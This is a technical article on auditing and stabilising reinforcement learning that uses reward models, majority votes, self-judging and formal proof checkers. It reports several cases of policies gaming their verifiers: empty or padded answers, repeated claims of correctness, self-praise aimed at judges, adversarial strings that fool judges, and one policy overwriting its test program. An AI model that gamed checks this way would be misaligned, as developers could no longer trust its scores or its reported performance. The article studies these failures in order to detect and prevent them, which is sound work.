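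### A procedure for regular audits

For an ORM that accepts answers above a threshold, an audit could go as follows.

1. Every 25 to 50 steps, have the current policy answer a set of held-out questions like those in training.
2. Score the answers, then draw one random sample from those the ORM accepts and another from those it rejects.
3. Label both samples with an answer key, an exact program or human graders who can't see the ORM's scores.
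4. Estimate accuracy and both error rates, and plot accuracy on the same chart as the training reward.
5. Record the share of groups with identical scores, the KL divergence from the starting policy, answer length and pass@k.

Audits have to be frequent because a policy can change quickly. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which empty answers took over within about 170 steps, so an audit every 200 steps could have found the problem only after they had taken over.

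Sampling rejected answers matters because false negatives are invisible among accepted ones. The two samples also need different weights. Let a be the acceptance rate, q the wrong share of accepted answers and m the correct share of rejected ones. Then

accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)m

false positive rate = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − m))

false negative rate = (1 − a)m / accuracy

Suppose the ORM accepts 90% of answers. The graders label 200 accepted answers and find 50 wrong, then label 200 rejected ones and find 20 correct. So q is 25% and m is 10%, and the policy's accuracy is 68.5%, well below the 90% acceptance rate. Only a quarter of accepted answers are wrong, but the false positive rate is 71% because the policy now gives few wrong answers that the ORM would reject. The false negative rate is 1.5%.

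### How many labels one audit needs

The 95% confidence interval for q in this example is roughly

0.25 ± 1.96 · √(0.25 · 0.75 / 200) = 0.25 ± 0.06

or 19% to 31%. The interval for accuracy is 68.5% plus or minus 5.4 points. If the next audit found that 35% of accepted answers were wrong, the ten-point rise would only just exceed its own margin of 8.9 points. Narrowing the interval for q to three points either way would take about 800 accepted answers. Small samples can easily mislead. Verma mentions a comparison on 36 examples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500, and with 36 examples the margin on an accuracy near 50% is 16 points.

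The calculation assumes independent answers, so labeling one answer per question is best. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the correlation between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question was 0.53. With that correlation, 200 answers, eight for each of 25 questions, carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 · 0.53), or 42, independent answers.

Detecting rare exploits takes more labels or better-chosen ones. If 1% of accepted answers contain an exploit, a random sample of 200 accepted answers has a 13% chance of containing no exploits. Oversampling hard questions, where exploits do the most harm, can help if the program reweights its averages to correct for it. False negatives can also be concentrated in hard questions. One verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

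The labels can be wrong. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong and graders mistakenly mark 5% of the correct ones as wrong, the measured error rate will be about 7%. A second grader should check the apparent errors, particularly when a program did the first marking. Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of model answers collected as wrong answers, 16.4% were actually correct.

### Random rewards and other controls

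Even a real rise in accuracy doesn't show that the verifier caused it. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from true ones, so using correct labels added only 7.7 points. Random rewards have a J of zero, so in theory the model should have learned nothing from them.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), which reported the effect, attributes it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the policy already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in something like Python code, and it tends to be more accurate when it does. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained little or nothing.

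The gain might instead come from memory. If the test questions were in the model's pre-training data, almost any further training might make it easier for the model to recall their answers. Formatting could also account for some of the gain, since Gupta and Joshi report that differences in how a program extracts the final answer can shift MATH scores by up to ten points.

These explanations can all be partly right. The difference between model families doesn't show whether a gain came from habit or memory, because both come from pre-training. A better test would use questions written after the model's training data ended, where a gain from memory should disappear but a gain from a useful habit should remain. Marking the same answers with a more lenient extraction program would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

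Anyone testing an outcome reward model (ORM) as a training signal should include a run with uninformative rewards, use at least two model families, and test on questions newer than the models. Shuffling the ORM's scores among the answers in each group is a better control than assigning rewards by coin flip, because it preserves the spread of the scores and removes only their connection to the answers. Each condition also needs several runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy could cheat by overwriting the test program, but only two of eight runs learned to do so.

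### Telling a stalled run from a hacked one

In a stalled run, scores no longer differ in useful ways, while in a hacked run they differ clearly but favour wrong answers. For rule-based rewards, Verma lists what to check first for each symptom, and much of that advice also applies to an outcome reward model (ORM). The measurements have to cover the whole run, because a hacked run eventually looks stalled once nearly every answer uses the exploit and earns the same score.

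| Measurement | Stalled run | Hacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Flat | Rising, then flat near its maximum |
| Reference reward | Flat, or drifting if updates follow noise | Flat or falling while the training reward rises |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | Roughly constant | Rising |
| Groups with identical scores | Common from when progress stops, unless noise separates the scores | Uncommon at first, common once the exploit has spread |
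| KL divergence from the starting policy | Small and steady, or growing slowly through noise | Growing, sometimes in a sudden jump |
| Answer length and wording | Little change | Often a marked change, such as empty, padded or repeated text |
| Pass@k, measured with true labels | Little change | Often falling, especially for large k |
| First thing to check | Spread of scores, answer extraction, and whether the policy ever solves the task | Accepted answers that the audit found wrong, and what they have in common |

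## Adding outside information to keep the loop learning

If an audit shows that a run has gone wrong, the developers have to change something before they continue. Repairs differ mainly in how much new information about correctness they give the policy and verifier. Those that add none require the fewest resources, but they usually only delay the failure.

### Repairs that add no information

With very small training steps, the reward determines the path the policy follows, and the learning rate determines how fast it moves along that path. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps before accuracy reaches the same peak and starts to fall. A KL penalty changes the path, but it holds back good changes as well as bad ones, and in the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues it only delayed the decline.

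Developers can also stop training after a fixed number of steps, but this works only if they know roughly when accuracy will peak. Majority-vote runs collapsed after anywhere from 20 to about 1,000 steps, so developers have to measure accuracy to find the peak for a new model and dataset.

Adding more judges brings in a little information, because different models make partly different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested whether this is enough. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved GSM8K problems and was then prompted to judge its own solutions. As judge, it read the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes".

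Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with the answer key. In longer runs, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had started repeating its answer many times and filling its solutions with claims that this answer was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the scores of four judges: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to produce wording that most of the judges accepted.

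### True answers on a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts prevented most of the damage by adding the correct answer to the judge's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of the prompts included answers, and declined slightly when only 1% did. They suggest that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness stable.

The size of the rewards may also explain why so few answers were enough. If a stock phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge isn't given the answer, the reward rises by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. When the judge is given the answer, it might assign 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one containing the phrase, a difference in reward of about 6.9. A prompt with the answer therefore discourages the phrase about 72 times as strongly as a prompt without it encourages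 the phrase. If 1% of prompts included the answer, they would offset about three quarters of the incentive to use the phrase. At 10%, the disincentive would be about eight times as large as the incentive.

This advantage exists only because the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does, so it would give both kinds of prompt updates of similar size, and 1% might be far too little. The experiment also covered only one small model on easy problems, most of which the model could solve before it learned the exploit.

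The same researchers trained a model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions, rewarding answers that exactly matched the labeled reference answer. In a second run, they also rewarded answers that a judge said the passage supported. Adding the judge raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test with passages that contradict common knowledge. But average accuracy on held-out questions like those in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. On DROP, which requires reasoning over the details of a paragraph, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

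### Choosing which answers to buy

If each true answer costs money, developers can try to buy the ones that will improve training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO-17k. The budget covered true answers for 20% of the problems, or about 3,400 per pass through the data, and the other labels came from majority votes.

They measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change the advantages:

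value = ‖A(true answer) − A(majority vote)‖

Suppose that five of eight sampled answers share a wrong result, two are right and one has a different wrong result. If the majority vote is the label, each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. If the true answer is the label, the two right answers get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.3.

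If the gradients for the eight answers have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between the two updates is 1 − 5.3²/16, or about −0.75, so training on the vote would move the policy mostly in the wrong direction. If the vote is already right, the distance is zero and buying the true answer would not change the update. If none of the eight answers is right, the true answer prevents a bad update, but there is no correct answer to reinforce.

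Developers can't calculate this distance without the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. Two small networks take as input the policy's internal representations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes are split. One network estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the problems with the most reliable votes and scales down their advantages by this probability. The other network estimates how many minority answers are right for each remaining problem, which determines the distance. CARE buys the true answers to the problems with the largest predicted distances and drops the rest of the remaining problems from the update. The purchased answers also help train the two networks.

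The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes elsewhere | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers chosen by how divided the votes are, votes elsewhere | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true answers chosen by actual distance, votes elsewhere | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
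| CARE with 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Getting the true answers to randomly chosen questions was no better than using votes alone, and those runs still collapsed. Choosing questions by how divided the votes were did little better than choosing at random. A divided vote shows that the policy is unsure, but not whether the true answer would change the update much.

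CARE's lead comes both from targeting which answers to buy and from dropping problems with doubtful votes. When Wang and colleagues removed the vote-labelled problems from the other runs and trained only on the purchased answers, accuracy rose in every case. Targeting also helped, since CARE's accuracy fell when it bought answers for randomly chosen doubtful problems.

With 20% of the answers, CARE came within about a point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models, but stayed four points behind for the 4B model. With 40% of the answers, it matched full labelling for the 1.7B model. It added little computation, and dropping problems from the update cut the time per step by 21%.

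### An exact checker every few steps

Another way to use fewer labels is to rely mostly on a verifier that is easier to run but less accurate, and occasionally on an exact one. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their decimal sums by alternating between the rule-based checker with deliberate errors and the original exact checker.

When the exact checker was used on every tenth step, runs that would have levelled off early kept improving, though with a delay. Runs that would have collapsed still collapsed, but a little more slowly. Preventing collapse required using the exact checker on every second step. Each run had 500 steps with 64 new questions per step, so the first schedule required exact checks on 3,200 questions and the second on 16,000. A program can check that many sums at almost no cost, but paying people to label that many answers would be expensive.

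This is far more than the 1% or 10% that stabilised the self-judged runs. That may be partly because the arithmetic runs used normalised advantages, so a training step scored by the faulty checker could change the policy as much as one scored by the exact checker. The exploit also competed with correct arithmetic from the start, when the policy solved only about a fifth of the problems, whereas in the self-judged runs it appeared after the policy had learned to solve most problems.

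Even when the exact checker prevented collapse, the policy usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the training steps that used it took computation but taught the policy nothing.

### Correcting for known error rates

Labels can also show how often a verifier is wrong, and the training program can correct the rewards accordingly. If the verifier returns r, the corrected reward is

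(r − FPR) / J

where J is again 1 − FPR − FNR. With an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.5, an accepted answer gets 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. If errors are random given whether an answer is correct, these values average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Dividing by a small J amplifies noise, and the program has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

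Gupta and Joshi report that corrections of this kind improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points with trained reward models and error rates estimated from labelled answers. A related correction failed when the wrong labels followed the policy's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested against an error that the policy can exploit. An error rate doesn't identify which answers cause the damage, whereas the audit-based correction in the previous section uses labels on individual answers.

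### What an exact check adds

An answer key supplies one label per question, but a checking program can label every new answer the policy produces. An ORM can do this too, but its labels add no information to what is already in its parameters. For an exact check,

I(truth ; check | answer, parameters) = H(truth | answer, parameters)

where H is the uncertainty that remains once the answer and the ORM's parameters are known. If a well-calibrated ORM gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the exact verdict adds about 0.72 bits.

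An exact check also returns the same result however confidently the policy words its answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall as the policy's style changes. This helps only if the check tests the property the developers want, which the ordinary check in the train puzzles didn't.

### A proof for the majority answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines majority voting with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The method selects the most common result among the policy's sampled answers. A separate pipeline translates the problem and that result into a formal statement and searches for a proof, which Lean then checks. If Lean accepts the proof, answers with that result get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Trying to prove only one result per group of answers saves computation. The check doesn't include the policy's explanation, so persuasive wording can't affect the verdict.

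If the pipeline fails to prove the majority answer, the answer may be wrong, or the pipeline may have mistranslated the problem or missed a proof. Rewarding the majority answer would bring back the risks of voting, while giving every answer zero would leave no training signal. JURY-RL instead penalises the unproven majority answer and favours minority answers that agree with one another.

Suppose five of eight answers share an unproven result, two share another result and one gives a third. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the advantages after normalisation are −0.74 for each of the five, +1.57 for each of the two and +0.58 for the last. If the majority was right and the pipeline failed to prove it, this update moves the policy away from the correct result. The method therefore depends on the prover not failing too often on correct answers.

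The researchers tested the method on three policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that it matched training on true labels on average across nine benchmarks, scoring 35.40 against 35.56 in one case. Chen and colleagues also found that it gave higher pass@k and more varied answers than training on true labels.

The gate can still accept wrong answers because Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. In the review, the pipeline's precision was 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 results it accepted were wrong. If a mistranslation lets any answer pass, the policy would also be rewarded for whatever answer it voted for.

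Even an unreliable tool can help if the program uses its verdicts cautiously. In another study in the review, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving those answers more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to filter answers made results worse.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

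He et al. tested self-verification on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, wrote arithmetic expressions and were then prompted to judge whether each one reached the target. The researchers call this judgment an external reward, but it came from the policy itself. An exact program measured the true reward.

Both models became more accurate than they did with a reward based on their confidence. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the true reward kept rising.

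This is encouraging, but the runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps, which may have been too short to show a collapse, since some confidence-based runs took about 1,000 steps to collapse. The task also suits self-checking, because the puzzle contains everything needed to verify an answer and the model only has to do the arithmetic. Even so, Simonds and Lopez found that a policy could exploit less explicit judging prompts on the same kind of puzzle. He et al. also found that prompt wording affected base models more than instruction-tuned ones.

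When a program can check answers exactly, it should determine the reward, and a learned verifier can help where the program gives no signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model only when every answer in a group has failed the exact check. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the main reward.

### Retraining the verifier as the policy changes

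Developers can also update the verifier with new labels. Gupta and Joshi cite the PRIME research, in which a process reward model trained in advance and then left fixed lost accuracy during reinforcement learning. PRIME instead keeps training its reward model on the policy's new answers, which an outside check labels by whether their final results are correct.

The source of the labels matters more than whether the two models train together. CARE's networks also learn during the run, and their labels come from the purchased answers. Wang and colleagues also cite CoVerRL, which trains a generator and a verifier together without labels. This may expose inconsistencies between the two models, but it can't correct a mistake they consistently share.

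Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and using a judge that changed with the policy. This suggests that updating a judge isn't harmful in itself. But the updated judge changed only because it shared the policy's parameters. They never trained it on its own verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a self-labelling ORM.

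Researchers can create some useful labels without human review by cutting a solution off before it reaches a result and labeling it wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that training a judge on such examples reduced its acceptance of the empty opening phrases described earlier to 0.1%, though this result comes only from tests on a fixed set of answers.

The review also covers a test by Li, Wu and Liu during reinforcement learning. They searched for short strings that made a prompted judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The mean fell much further because a few runs had produced most of the false positives. Across two datasets, the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives.

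A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Developers would therefore have to repeat the search as training continues and include the unusual answers the current policy has learned to write.

### Developers' published choices

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that popularised reinforcement learning with automatic checks, chose rule-based rewards because these are harder to hack. Gupta and Joshi consider this choice sound because the errors made by rules that match final answers are mostly false negatives, which do less harm than false positives at the same J.

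Rules can't settle every task, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives a judge nine times the weight of its rule-based check. The judge gives five ratings from 1 to 5, and the program multiplies their average by five. The rule-based check covers only some of the data and gives either 0 or 25.

If the program takes a weighted average, failing the rule-based check lowers the score by 2.5 points, and raising every rating by one adds 4.5. Self-praise that raised the average rating by 0.6 would therefore raise the score even if it made the prediction fail the check. This may be why the team didn't rely on the rule-based check alone to prevent self-praise.

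The team tried two simpler rewards first. In one, the judge saw the real output and picked the prediction closer to it, either the policy's or the starting model's. Training was slow because the reward was only 0 or 1, and the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system. This hardly worked because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

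Training could also collapse for reasons unrelated to the judge. When the team took several training examples from the same interaction, the examples shared long openings and training failed quickly. Using only one example from each interaction solved this without adding any information about correctness.

### Mathematics with answers to 5% of the problems

Suppose a developer has 20,000 mathematics problems and answers to 1,000 of them. A reasonable split would use 500 of the answered problems to train the policy, 200 to train an outcome reward model (ORM) and 300 for audits. With one sampled answer per problem, an audit on 300 problems estimates accuracy to within about six percentage points.

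The developer should first train the policy on the 500 problems alone, using an exact checker. Any run that uses the unlabelled problems then has to beat this one on the audit set. The comparison matters because adding unreliable votes made most methods in the CARE experiments worse.

Sampling 16 answers to each of the 200 problems gives 3,200 labelled answers, and the developer can repeat this with the current policy every 50 steps or so without buying new labels. The policy shouldn't train on these problems, because it would soon solve most of them and leave the ORM few mistakes to learn from.

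The ORM can then help select from the 19,000 unlabelled problems. If majority votes are right on 60% of them, using every vote as a label would add 7,600 wrong labels. Keeping only the most reliable quarter would add 380, if 92% of those votes are right. The 500 problems with true answers would then make up nearly 10% of the training set. Every batch should include some of them.

If the developer can obtain answers to more problems, the best ones to choose are those where the ORM gives the majority answer a low score and a correction would change the update most. A Lean pipeline could make more of the majority votes usable, but the developer should first compare its results with some of the known answers. If accuracy on the audit set falls while the training reward rises, the developer should stop training and return to the best checkpoint.

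### Open-ended writing with no answer key

An essay has no final result to check, so people first have to decide what counts as an improvement. They can write criteria for a judge, preferably with examples of good answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, criteria written with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for criteria written without them.

The developer can then use a frozen judge from another model family and show it only the finished text. Programs can check anything with a definite answer, such as length or whether a quotation matches its source. Before training, the developer should also test the judge on empty responses, repeated text and essays that include praise of their own quality.

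A second model can't safely replace human readers. In one study in the review, policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge that supplied the reference reward, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. In another, researchers gave judges deliberate biases, and policies exploited six of the eight after 68 to 478 steps.

People should therefore compare the current policy's writing with the starting model's every 25 to 50 steps, without seeing the criteria. A hundred comparisons are enough to notice a large decline but not to confirm a small gain, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points when the two models are evenly matched.

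If nobody can provide these comparisons, the developer should leave the policy unchanged and use the judge only to choose among the policy's drafts. Choosing the best of eight drafts keeps the KL divergence from the original policy to at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, while continued training on the judge's scores can move the policy much further.
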